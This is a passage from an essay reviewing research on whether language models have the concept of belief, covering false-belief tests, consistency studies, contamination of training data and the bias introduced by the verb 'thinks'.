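The models were much better at accepting good evidence than at rejecting weak evidence, by 46 percentage points for MiniMax-M2.5 and 69 for GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues also compared pairs of items that shared the same story, initial belief and type of evidence but differed in whether the evidence was good enough. On average, the models answered both items in a pair correctly only 26.7% of the time.

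Having the models reason step by step hardly helped. Chan and colleagues examined eight models more closely, using items with an added distracting detail. Step-by-step reasoning improved the rejection of weak evidence by 2.4 points on average but reduced the acceptance of good evidence by 2.1.

Some of the supposed errors are reasonable. When the evidence was weak, 49.4% of the models' answers gave the character the new belief, and another 25.9% said that she would be unsure. Someone who sees a carton of almond milk beside her coffee might well be less sure that the coffee contains oat milk, though the answers that had Noor change her mind completely are harder to defend. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that her confidence could fall, but they count only the original belief as correct. The people who labelled the items also sometimes disagreed with one another.

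One possible explanation for both these results and Ullman's is that the models give too much weight to whatever the story draws attention to, such as the label on a transparent bag or the carton beside the cup. If so, they are not working out what the character has reason to believe.

### Lacking a concept and failing to apply it

Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads but reach 55,593 with pencil and paper. Ullman's machine might likewise have an ability it cannot always apply, so its failure does not prove that it only memorised the easy answers. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular test. A difficult story can test memory, vocabulary or physical reasoning as well as theory of mind.

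This defence could excuse any failure unless its defenders specify what kind of help would bring out the ability. If a model has the concept of belief but loses track of the story, letting it write out its reasoning should help, just as working on paper helps people multiply. Claude's improvement from 7 to 10 points fits this prediction.

If reasoning helps a model track beliefs, it should also help when the character is right. De Haan and colleagues reproduce relevant results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. On a set of stories like Sally's, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) answered 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions correctly with brief reasoning. With longer reasoning, it answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. More reasoning made it more likely to say that the character was mistaken. For o1,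 an earlier OpenAI model, true-belief scores rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning, while false-belief scores stayed close to 100%. So reasoning sometimes helps a model apply what it knows, but it can also strengthen a bias.

The paper-and-pencil defence fits the transparent-bag story poorly, because that story is hardly longer or more complicated than the original. In 2023, GPT-4 needed an explicit statement that Anna recognised what she saw, not more room to work. If a person needed the same help with every such story, we would conclude that she lacked part of the robust concept of belief.

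These failures are weaker evidence against models having the deflationary concept. If a model wrongly answers that Sam expects chocolate, it has still described her as mistaken, so its error does not suggest that it cannot distinguish what she believes from what is true. The model may be following a rule about labels without grasping that difference, but the wrong answer does not show this.

Asking where Adu thinks the flower is, first as he opens the door and then after he has looked around the room, would help to separate the explanations. A model that has the concept, and took the original question to be about his first move, should answer "chest" and then "suitcase". A model that relies on the plot would probably answer "chest" both times, much as GPT-3.5 kept naming the basket after John had looked around. People would need to answer the same questions, to show how often someone with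 the concept gets them wrong. The leading models of late 2026 would also need to take the test, since none of the studies of altered stories included them.

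## The view that the concept requires a theory of how beliefs cause actions

Some researchers care more about how a model reaches its answers than about the answers themselves. They think a model could answer correctly on every altered version of a false-belief story and still lack the concept of belief. In their view, someone who has the concept knows how beliefs combine with desires to cause actions, and can apply this knowledge in situations that look nothing alike, both to predict what people will do and to infer from their actions what they think and want.

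### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues distinguish models that match people's answers from models that compute those answers as people do. They also describe a stricter standard, which a model meets only if its computation uses a theory of how mental states cause behaviour and works backwards from someone's actions to their mental states.

The robot programmed to pass the mirror test matches a child only in behaviour. It would also raise its arm if the red dot were on someone else's forehead, and it would ignore a green dot on its own. A tester who tried only red dots and mirrors would miss this. Hu and colleagues compare testing social behaviours one at a time to listing every possible multiplication problem. They prefer tests that keep the principle the same and change the situation. In one such test, a program learns from scenes in which a figure saves effort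 by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It then judges scenes in which the figure can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

For belief, the principle has to include desire. Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard does not settle what he will do. He will open that cupboard if he wants chocolate, but he may avoid it if he is trying to give chocolate up. In the standard story he wants the chocolate, so the rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer. A program that follows this rule might hold the entry "Maxi: blue cupboard", but the entry records a belief, rather than where he last stood, only if the program connects it with what he would do.

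This view requires more than Roskies's robust reading, which mentions false beliefs and what would make them false, but not desires. One can defend the addition by arguing that an observer cannot see beliefs and must infer them from behaviour, so she needs some idea of how beliefs affect behaviour. The deflationary reading requires no such theory, because a thinker can understand that she may be wrong without having any view about why people act.

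In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot meet the requirement. He draws on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, for the claim that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. If theory of mind is a causal theory, it follows that they don't have one. But besides recording which events occur together, text contains people's explanations of why someone opened a cupboard, and reports of what happened when someone else moved the chocolate. Testing a model is a better way to settle whether it can learn causes from such material.

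### Fruit in a room and films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, designed such a test and ran it in November 2024 on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released that May. In their view, a theory of mind need not resemble the human one, but it must be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. An abstract theory works the same way whatever the situation is about. A consistent theory's predictions of actions fit its explanations of them.

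To test coherence, the researchers invented a setting called ContainerWorld. Jason stands in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open. The researchers wrote 243 stories, one for every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

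Jason should cross the room only if he thinks that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. Leaving aside the actual contents, which he can't see, there are 9 × 3 = 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If he likes only apples, he should cross when he thinks that the box holds oranges and the basket holds either apples or both fruits, which makes two combinations. There are two more if he likes only oranges. The box is therefore the right answer in

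23 / 27 ≈ 85%

of cases, and a model that always said "box" would look impressive. However, GPT-4o's answers agreed better with the full rule than with "always the box", or with other rules that left out beliefs, desires or costs. Muchovej and colleagues took this as a sign that its predictions might be coherent.

They then rewrote every story about a film festival where the character does not speak the local language. Each detail of this MovieWorld corresponds to one in ContainerWorld:

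| ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|
| Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |
| The box beside him | A film that starts in 5 minutes |
| The basket about 50 steps away | A film that starts in 90 minutes |
| The effort of walking | The time spent waiting |

The films last two hours, so he can see only one of them. A model with a single theory should send him to the later film whenever it sent him to the basket. It should also draw matching conclusions when it learns what he did and has to infer what he believes or likes. A correlation of 1 would mean that its answers followed the same pattern in both worlds, and 0 that they were unrelated:

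| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's predictions about fruit accounted for only about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in its predictions about films. The full rule still fitted its answers best in MovieWorld, but less well than before. The next best rule ignored beliefs.

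GPT-4o's inferences about belief carried over between the two worlds much better than its other inferences, but the correlation of 0.78 shows only that its answers were fairly stable, not that they were right. The stories for these questions also stated what the containers or films really were. A model that confused belief with reality, and so always answered that Jason believes the truth, would give matching answers in both worlds and score a perfect correlation.

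A low correlation can also arise without a difference in theory. Muchovej and colleagues think that the fit to the full rule probably fell because the cost changed from effort to time. Someone might mind waiting an hour and a half more than walking across a room, or might not mind because he could have dinner in the meantime, and so answer the paired stories differently while using the same theory. This only partly explains the results for inferences of desire, where the correlation was lowest. If someone thinks that the early film is a romance and the late one an action film, and he waits for the late one, he presumably likes action films, however he feels about waiting.

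To test consistency, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within each world. Suppose that Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. Suppose also that GPT-4o had given this a probability of 0.9 if he thought that the box held oranges, and 0.1 if he thought that it held apples. (The numbers are invented.) If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule says that the walk should raise the probability that he thinks it holds oranges to

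0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A model that answered 50% would be using one view of Jason to predict his actions and another to explain them. Because a model might have a theory without following Bayes's rule, the researchers also ran an easier check of whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the mental state it had inferred from that action.

GPT-4o scored below the maximum on both checks in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but these scores show only that the two are not fully consistent. The failures on the easier check are more serious, since any belief and desire that led to the action would have passed.

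The researchers expected other models to do equally badly, but allowed that later ones might develop a theory of mind. Nobody appears to have repeated the three studies on a newer model, but an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some reason to expect a different result. Models read an unexpected-transfer story and estimated how likely the object's owner was to look in each container. GPT-4o gave the original container 43% on average when the story did not reveal where the object had gone, and about 77% when it did, although the owner's knowledge was the same in both cases. GPT-5, from August 2025, was nearly perfect in both. Results from one kind of story can't show that GPT-5 has a general theory, but they do show that later models need not share GPT-4o's instability.

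### Knowing that Mary is unaware

If beliefs cause actions, a model that can say what someone believes should also be able to predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that she can't see into the can.

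A later version of the study includes GPT-5. Guessing would give 50% on each question:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

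GPT-5 nearly always answered that people like Mary were unaware of the problem, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that they would act as if they knew.

The high scores on awareness are less informative than they look, because the character is unaware in every story. A model that always gave that answer would score 100%, and there are no control stories in which the character is aware. A bias towards answering "no" could also lower the scores on judgement, where the right answer is always that the action was reasonable. That bias can't explain the drop on behaviour, because the behaviour question offers two actions to choose between.

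The judgement question is also weak because a model may take "reasonable" to mean wise in light of the facts. Explaining one wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the action unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue", which fits that reading. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none raised the score above 30%. Even so, the behaviour question is the better test of whether a model connects belief with action.

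GPT-4o's written reasoning about one behaviour question shows how it went wrong. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous, that the neighbour would care about safety, and that he would therefore keep his distance and alert animal control. The model never established whether he knew about the snake.

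Including the model's own answer about awareness in the prompt often fixed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. When also instructed to think carefully about what each person is aware of, three models averaged 94% to 97% across the three questions.

So these models could usually predict what a person would do from that person's ignorance, once the ignorance had been stated. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to consider other minds, and then reasoning correctly about them. They complain that most tests of language models cover only the second step. Asking what Sally thinks prompts a model to consider her mind, but asking what Emily's neighbour will do does not. GPT-4o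 seems to have failed because it didn't consider the neighbour's mind at all.

### Acting on what someone else will do

A model that predicts what Mary will do is still only answering questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a model should also have to use its predictions. They call the ability to predict other people's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to theirs functional theory of mind. They say we take for granted that the two go together in people.

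Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses each move equally often earns

(1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0

and so does 1 point a round worse than the best possible play. Llama-2 70B, from 2023, did 0.97 points worse, almost as if it were choosing at random. Yet it predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have done only 0.05 points worse than the best play. Choosing at random makes sense against a clever stranger, because nobody can exploit it, but not against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row.

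It is less clear what this shows about the concept of belief. Riemer and colleagues also put the opponent's actual next move in the prompt for Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model. It still scored 0.24 points a round below the best play, compared with 0.08 below for a simple program that learned the game from scratch. A player who knows that the next move will be rock does not need to think about anyone's mind, so the model's failure here was in choosing a reply. The researchers also say that functional theory of mind does not require an internal model of mental states. They want tests of more demanding behaviour, whereas Muchovej and colleagues want evidence of the theory behind the behaviour.

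A model can also play better than its predictions about the other player suggest. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, did only 0.07 points a round worse than the best play, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time. The best replies to its predictions would have done 0.54 points worse. A model's answers about another player can therefore understate what guides its moves, as well as overstate it.

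Other tests make the right action depend on what someone believes. In November 2024, Lombardi and Lenci tested GPT-4o-mini on such scenes for *Doing Things with Words* (2025). In one, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know this, the listener should take the question as a request and explain the problem. If each knows that the other knows, the speaker is more likely asking whether the window will open. The model often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. It was a small model even for its time, so the result is weak evidence about the best models.

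*EnactToM* (2026) found that newer models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at acting on them while coordinating with others in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, seven models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts. That standard is severe, because a model that succeeds in 5% of individual attempts, as OpenAI's o3 (2025) did, would succeed three times in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. The tasks also require planning and coordination, so a model could fail them while understanding everyone's beliefs.

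The test that bears most directly on false belief has the model act within the story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs in characters by moving people and objects. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could bring her into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send her out and then take the clock away. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some required several beliefs to hold at once. Each goal also had a matching story with questions about what the characters believed.

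These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Achieved the goal by acting | Answered every question about the matching story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 34% | 84% |

Three of the models were much better at answering than at acting, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It was the only model to outperform the 40 people who did the tasks with a click-and-drag display. A model has to work out which events would produce the intended belief, so a rule about where people last saw things would not be enough. It could still succeed with a rule linking what people see to what they believe. The characters go wherever the model sends them, so it never has to consider what they want.

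GPT-5 achieved the goal in 276 (82%) of the 338 false-belief items on which it answered every question correctly, and in 74 (73%) of the 102 on which it got a question wrong. If it relied on a single understanding to answer and to act, one might expect it to fail at both on the same items. The weak association could mean that GPT-5 uses separate methods for answering and acting, or that most of its errors are slips, which would fall on different items each time.

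Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may not have one general ability, because its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did. On the false-belief tasks, the standard deviation across five settings was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people. But with 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of about 4 points. The human figures also pool many people, so they can't show how consistent any one person was. Slater and colleagues say their results do not show whether GPT-5 and people succeed by similar processes.

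### How much consistency a concept requires

People have the concept of belief, but they don't apply it consistently either. In one laboratory task, a "director" who cannot see some of the objects on display asks the participant to pick one. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly's finding that adults often choose an object the director can't see. Many adults also failed the altered stories about transparent containers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which discusses AI agents that act on vague instructions without asking what the user meant, remarks that people also often fail to use their theory of mind in practice.

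Perfect consistency is therefore too strict a standard. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations at or near the maximum from anything with a theory of mind, but they report no figures for people. If people's predictions about fruit and films correlated at 0.9, GPT-4o's 0.48 would be strong evidence that it lacked something they have, but the evidence would be much weaker if people's correlation were 0.6. *SimpleToM* does compare models with people, and it found that people's accuracy dropped much less than the models' when the questions moved from awareness to behaviour and judgement. That comparison used only 50 stories, but it suggests that the models' drop is not just the kind of carelessness people also show.

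The consistency also need not come from a theory. Hu and colleagues note that people may instead predict others' actions by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's place and seeing what they would decide. If so, people would fail a test that required a theory, and we would have to conclude that they lack the concept of belief. Muchovej and colleagues' tests avoid this problem, because someone who simulated Jason with the same decision-making each time would also treat the fruit and the films alike. The tests require a stable connection between beliefs, desires and actions, however a thinker produces it.

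The kind of inconsistency may matter more than the amount. A model that describes minds well but acts badly on those descriptions may be unable to reason from beliefs to actions. Alternatively, it may have that ability but not use it unprompted, or it may reason correctly and then choose the wrong action. Only the inability to reason from beliefs to actions would show that the concept is missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement after a reminder suggests that it had the ability but needed prompting to use it, while Llama-3's trouble with a known opponent suggests a problem with choosing actions.

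Someone who holds that the concept requires a theory can reply that understanding that people act on beliefs includes considering what they know without being prompted. A person who needed a reminder in every case would seem to have learned a fact about beliefs without understanding how beliefs affect actions. This is a fair objection to models that always need the reminder, but it has less force against a model that needs it occasionally, as people do. GPT-5 falls somewhere between the two, scoring 64% on behaviour in *SimpleToM* and 80% when it had to create false beliefs itself.

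GPT-4o's results are harder to explain as lapses, because it treated paired problems differently when only the subject matter changed. Muchovej and colleagues considered whether it might have many narrow theories, one for each kind of situation, but took its inconsistency within each world as evidence against even narrow theories. A model with enough narrow theories could agree with people in almost every situation and still have no general idea of what a belief is. Behaviour alone may not distinguish such a model from one with a general theory and occasional lapses, though researchers could look for a difference in the activations.

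## Whether the training text supplies the answers

A language model's training text contains a great deal about mistaken people, including the stories psychologists use in false-belief tests. This text could supply the answers in two ways. The model may have seen the test item itself. Or it may have learned how such stories usually go, so that it predicts that anyone who puts something down and leaves the room will later look in the wrong place. Writing new items prevents the first problem but not the second.

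### Whether a model has seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Researchers can check for it by searching the data, but the companies behind the leading commercial models keep theirs secret. Trott and colleagues consider contamination virtually impossible to detect in such models. Open-weight models do not always solve this problem, because a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, without the training data. Only a few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, release both.

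Researchers who cannot search the training data sometimes test the model instead. Chan and colleagues adapted the stories in *MuSeToM* from two older collections, which many models could have been trained on. To check for memorisation, they asked a model to produce an example from a named collection and to continue a story from its first sentence. They found no sign that it had memorised the stories, but accepted that they could not rule out contamination. A model may also have learned from a story it cannot recite.

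Another precaution is to write new items, as Kosinski did for his forty tasks. Hu and colleagues point out that such items do not stay new, because a company can keep training a commercial model after its release and may include questions that testers have typed in or failures that critics have published. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. A machine that answers multiplication questions from a stored table would score higher each time someone added the answer to a question it had got wrong, but it would not have learned to multiply.

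Hu and colleagues describe a risk but do not document a case of it. Training on Ullman's published stories is a poor explanation of how the reasoning models of 2025 passed most of the new alterations that de Haan and colleagues wrote. To pass those, the models would have had to learn something more general from Ullman's stories, such as to check whether a container is see-through.

The Allen Institute's OLMo models allow a more direct check. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for Trott's 192 passages in the training data of OLMo 2 (2024) and OLMo 3 (2025). After setting aside unlikely sources, they searched the remaining post-training data, about 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3. None contained a passage or its questions word for word. The text from the main prediction stage was far too large to search this way, so they ruled out sources such as mathematical proofs and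 computer code, then checked an index of the web pages that made up much of the rest. The index listed seven copies of pages from the archives that hold the passages, but the program that collected the pages had not saved the passages themselves.

OLMo 2 is therefore very unlikely to be reciting its answers. But a search for exact wording would miss a story retold with other names and objects, and such copies can affect test results. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Every item in one set of programming exercises had at least one such duplicate. None of the standard methods for cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers found.

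Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training. It did not rise on a related test, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test throughout.

None of these tests was about false belief. If the finding carries over to false-belief tests, a model that has read many retellings of Sally's story could do better on 192 passages it has never seen without doing better on belief tasks with a different plot. Searching the training data can't show whether this happens, so researchers have to look at how the model answers.

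### Models that recognise the test

De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes named the test they were taking while working out an answer, as Claude did with Adu's flower. With reasoning turned off, Claude also called the story of Jake's shoebox a "classic example" of how a label can influence belief, although the label was Jake's own.

Such remarks show that the models' training text included descriptions of the test, but not that the models take their answers from those descriptions. A psychology student would also recognise Sally and still notice if she had stayed in the room. Recognition is a problem when a model ignores the details of the story, as Claude seems to have done with Adu.

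De Haan and colleagues argue that recognizing tests from the training text cannot explain most of the improvement since 2023, because newer models also do better on other tasks. The models they tested made no mistakes on stories about lies, jokes or white lies, and only a few partial ones on stories about sarcasm and double bluffs. However, the stories follow a test that a psychologist published in 1994, so the training text may describe that test. De Haan and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out recognition for all of their tests.

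Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, tried to keep models from recognizing the stories by having a program generate them. The program moves characters at random between connected places, apart from a few fixed events: Bob and Alice meet, Alice goes somewhere else, and later she moves to a third place without Bob's knowledge. The model has to say where Bob thinks she is. GPT-4 (2023) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) both scored 100% on the classic Sally story, but 75% and 87% respectively on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same program.

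The lower scores suggest that the familiar plot had helped both models. Both still scored far higher than they would have by naming Alice's real location, which is always wrong. But Bob is mistaken in all of these stories, so a rule such as naming Alice's second-to-last location would also work.

The researchers also wrote stories with 100 events and asked what one character thinks another character thinks. On these, GPT-5.4 scored only 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which is about two years older. Most models were better at giving the same location when the question did not mention anyone's thoughts, so the difficulty can't come only from keeping track of a long story.

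### Passages designed to block simple cues

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, the study that produced the 192 passages, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept the familiar plot but tried to make its usual cues useless. In one scenario, Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, and then Anna comes in. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen for something to eat, and Anna moves the book to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen.

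Sean leaves and comes back in both versions, so a model that predicts a false belief whenever someone leaves the room will get half the passages wrong. The sweater lets the passage mention the basket before the book is in it, so that the two places come up equally often and in every order.

Some cues remain. In the published examples, the character "watches" the move in the true-belief version, so a program could get them all right by searching for that word. The models score too low to be following such a rule reliably.

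OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, assigned the higher probability to the right place in 74.5% of the passages, matching the best of the 41 open-weight models that Trott and colleagues tested later. Among those 41, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The amount of training text made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for size.

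The human score of 82.7% excludes 513 of the 1,156 people recruited online because they failed at least one of two check questions, which asked where the object really was at the beginning and at the end. With those people included, accuracy among everyone who answered with one of the two places was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests those people were not paying attention, so 82.7% is probably the better estimate of what people can do. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on 86% of the items, so misreading the story could explain only some of its errors.

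### What the word "thinks" does

In the 17 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, ending a passage with where Sean "thinks" the book is, instead of where he "goes to get" it, raised accuracy on false-belief passages and lowered it on true-belief ones. These are the results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main text-prediction stage, with 48 passages behind each figure:

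| Size of OLMo 2 (parameters) | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

When the last sentence described an action, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always named the place where the object really was, whatever the character had seen. The largest model was right in 83.3% and 75.0% of these passages, which averages 79% and is close to people's overall score. With "thinks", it named the old place in most passages of both kinds. (The 13-billion-parameter model averages 64% here, less than in Trott and colleagues' study, which tested finished models and calculated the probabilities differently.)

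One possible explanation is that the word "thinks" can suggest that a belief is false. "Thinks" is non-factive, meaning that it does not imply that what follows is true. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that Bo went, but "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" does not. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would normally say "knows", so saying "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or that Alex is wrong. Linguists call this weak suggestion an anti-presupposition. A reader who knows that the book is in the basket may therefore expect a different place to follow the words "Sean thinks the book is in the".

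A model could learn to associate "thinks" with being mistaken without reading any false-belief stories, because people often use the word about someone who is wrong, so removing every copy of the test from the training data would not prevent it.

To test whether the verb was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the activations of a post-trained OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, recorded the activations at the final word of each passage, and called the difference in activations between the two kinds of ending a "think vector". Adding this vector to the activations while the model reads a passage that ends with an action should make the model respond more as if the passage had contained "thinks". Subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

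The results mostly fitted this prediction. In passages that ended with an action, adding the vector raised accuracy on false belief and lowered it on true belief, and subtracting it did the reverse. Subtracting it also improved the answers to true-belief passages that said "thinks". However, adding it to false-belief passages that said "thinks" made the answers worse. The model had almost always answered those correctly without the vector, so adding it may simply have disrupted the model. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the vector from the other eleven, so it could not have contained that scenario's answer.

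The experiment is a causal intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation between the verb and the answers. But it used one small model and two verbs. The vector also captures every difference between the two story endings, including grammar. The model could respond to the vector this way whether or not it also kept track of what Sean believes.

Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened the effect and further training to reason strengthened it, but neither removed it. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the answers from the probabilities of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first.

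### Whether the bias counts against having the concept

People have the same bias. After seeing it in the models, Trott and colleagues looked for it in the 613 answers people gave in the first study. The word "thinks" multiplied the odds that a person would name the starting place by about 2.8. The median for the 41 models was about 2.9, and roughly half of them had a weaker bias than people.

Nobody concludes from this that people lack the concept of belief, so the bias can't show that models lack it. It may reflect something competent speakers have to know. Davidson thought we need the concept of belief because people can be wrong, and anyone who associates "thinks" with being wrong has learned part of that connection. But having the association is much less than having the concept, because a model with the association can still treat a character as mistaken when the character is right.

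What matters more is how strongly the rest of the story affects the answer. Suppose that a reader's log-odds for the starting place are 2 when Sean missed the move and −2 when he watched it, and that "thinks" adds 1 in both cases:

- Sean missed the move: 2 + 1 = 3, so the reader names the box, which is right.
- Sean watched the move: −2 + 1 = −1, so the reader names the basket, which is also right.

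Now suppose that a model has the same bias but pays less attention to what Sean saw, so that its log-odds start at 0.5 and −0.5:

- Sean missed the move: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the model names the box, which is right.
- Sean watched the move: −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the model names the box again, which is wrong.

The numbers are invented, but they match what Trott and colleagues found. People showed about as much bias from "thinks" as the average model, but what the character had seen affected them much more than it affected any of the 41 models. The models' weak response to what the character saw is therefore better evidence against them than the bias is. However, the models were fairly small, and the largest OLMo 2 model's results with "goes to get" suggest that the response grows with size.

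### The character who moved the object

If OLMo 2 worked out each character's belief from what that character saw, the belief of the person who moved the object would be the easiest to get right. Rivière, Jones and Trott tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) by changing one name in each of the 192 passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The original passage ends with a question about where David thinks the wine is, and the new one ends with the same question about Marta. She put the wine in the fridge herself, so the right answer is always the fridge.

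When the last sentence said what Marta "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model gave the garage the higher probability. The garage's probability also rose when David had missed the move, although his ignorance is no evidence of what Marta knows. Of the seven models in the study, only the smallest, with 14 million parameters, made a similar mistake.

The other models' better results don't show understanding, because most of them tended to name the object's real location whoever the question was about, which happens to be right for Marta. OLMo 2 13B did best of the seven on the original passages, but its errors about Marta suggest that it got some of those right by linking "thinks" and an absent character with the old location. That link would give the right answer for David and the wrong one for Marta. Rivière and colleagues did not give the new passages to people, but probably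 few attentive readers would say that Marta thinks the wine is in the garage.

The researchers also asked where the object was at the start and end of each story, who had first placed it, and who had moved it. OLMo 2 13B learned to answer the location questions earlier in training than the belief questions, and it was generally more accurate on the location questions. It usually identified the person who had moved the object correctly, but it tended to give the same person when asked who had first placed it. Simplifying the wording did not help.

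These answers are inconsistent. David believes that the wine is in the garage because he put it there and did not see it leave. A model that names the garage for David, but says that Marta put the wine there, has probably not followed that reasoning. It has the information that Marta moved the wine to the fridge, but doesn't use it when asked what she thinks. The robust concept of belief requires a grasp of what would make Marta's belief false, which the model therefore seems to lack.

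Changes in the model's accuracy during training support the same conclusion. Rivière and colleagues tested copies of the model saved at different points. Late in the main stage of training, its accuracy suddenly dropped on true-belief passages that say "thinks", just as it rose on false-belief passages that describe an action. The character in those true-belief passages knows everything the reader knows, so a model could answer correctly without considering anyone's mind. More training text made the model worse at them, as one would expect if it was learning a pattern of wording.

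Post-training clearly improved the same model's answers to false-belief passages that end with an action, where the word "thinks" cannot explain the improvement. Its errors on true-belief passages with "thinks" stayed much the same. The model may therefore have some ability to respond to what a character has seen, and a separate habit that often overrides it.

### Learning the concept from language

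Even a model that answers these passages entirely from patterns in text may have the concept of belief, because children may also acquire the concept partly from language. Psychologists who think they do point to verbs such as "know" and "believe", to the structure of conversation, and to sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Children who have mastered such language tend to do better on false-belief tests, and some training studies suggest that learning it helps them pass.

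A sceptic therefore has to argue that the model learned only a substitute for the concept. The errors about Marta support this for OLMo 2 13B, because they show what the model could not do after training.

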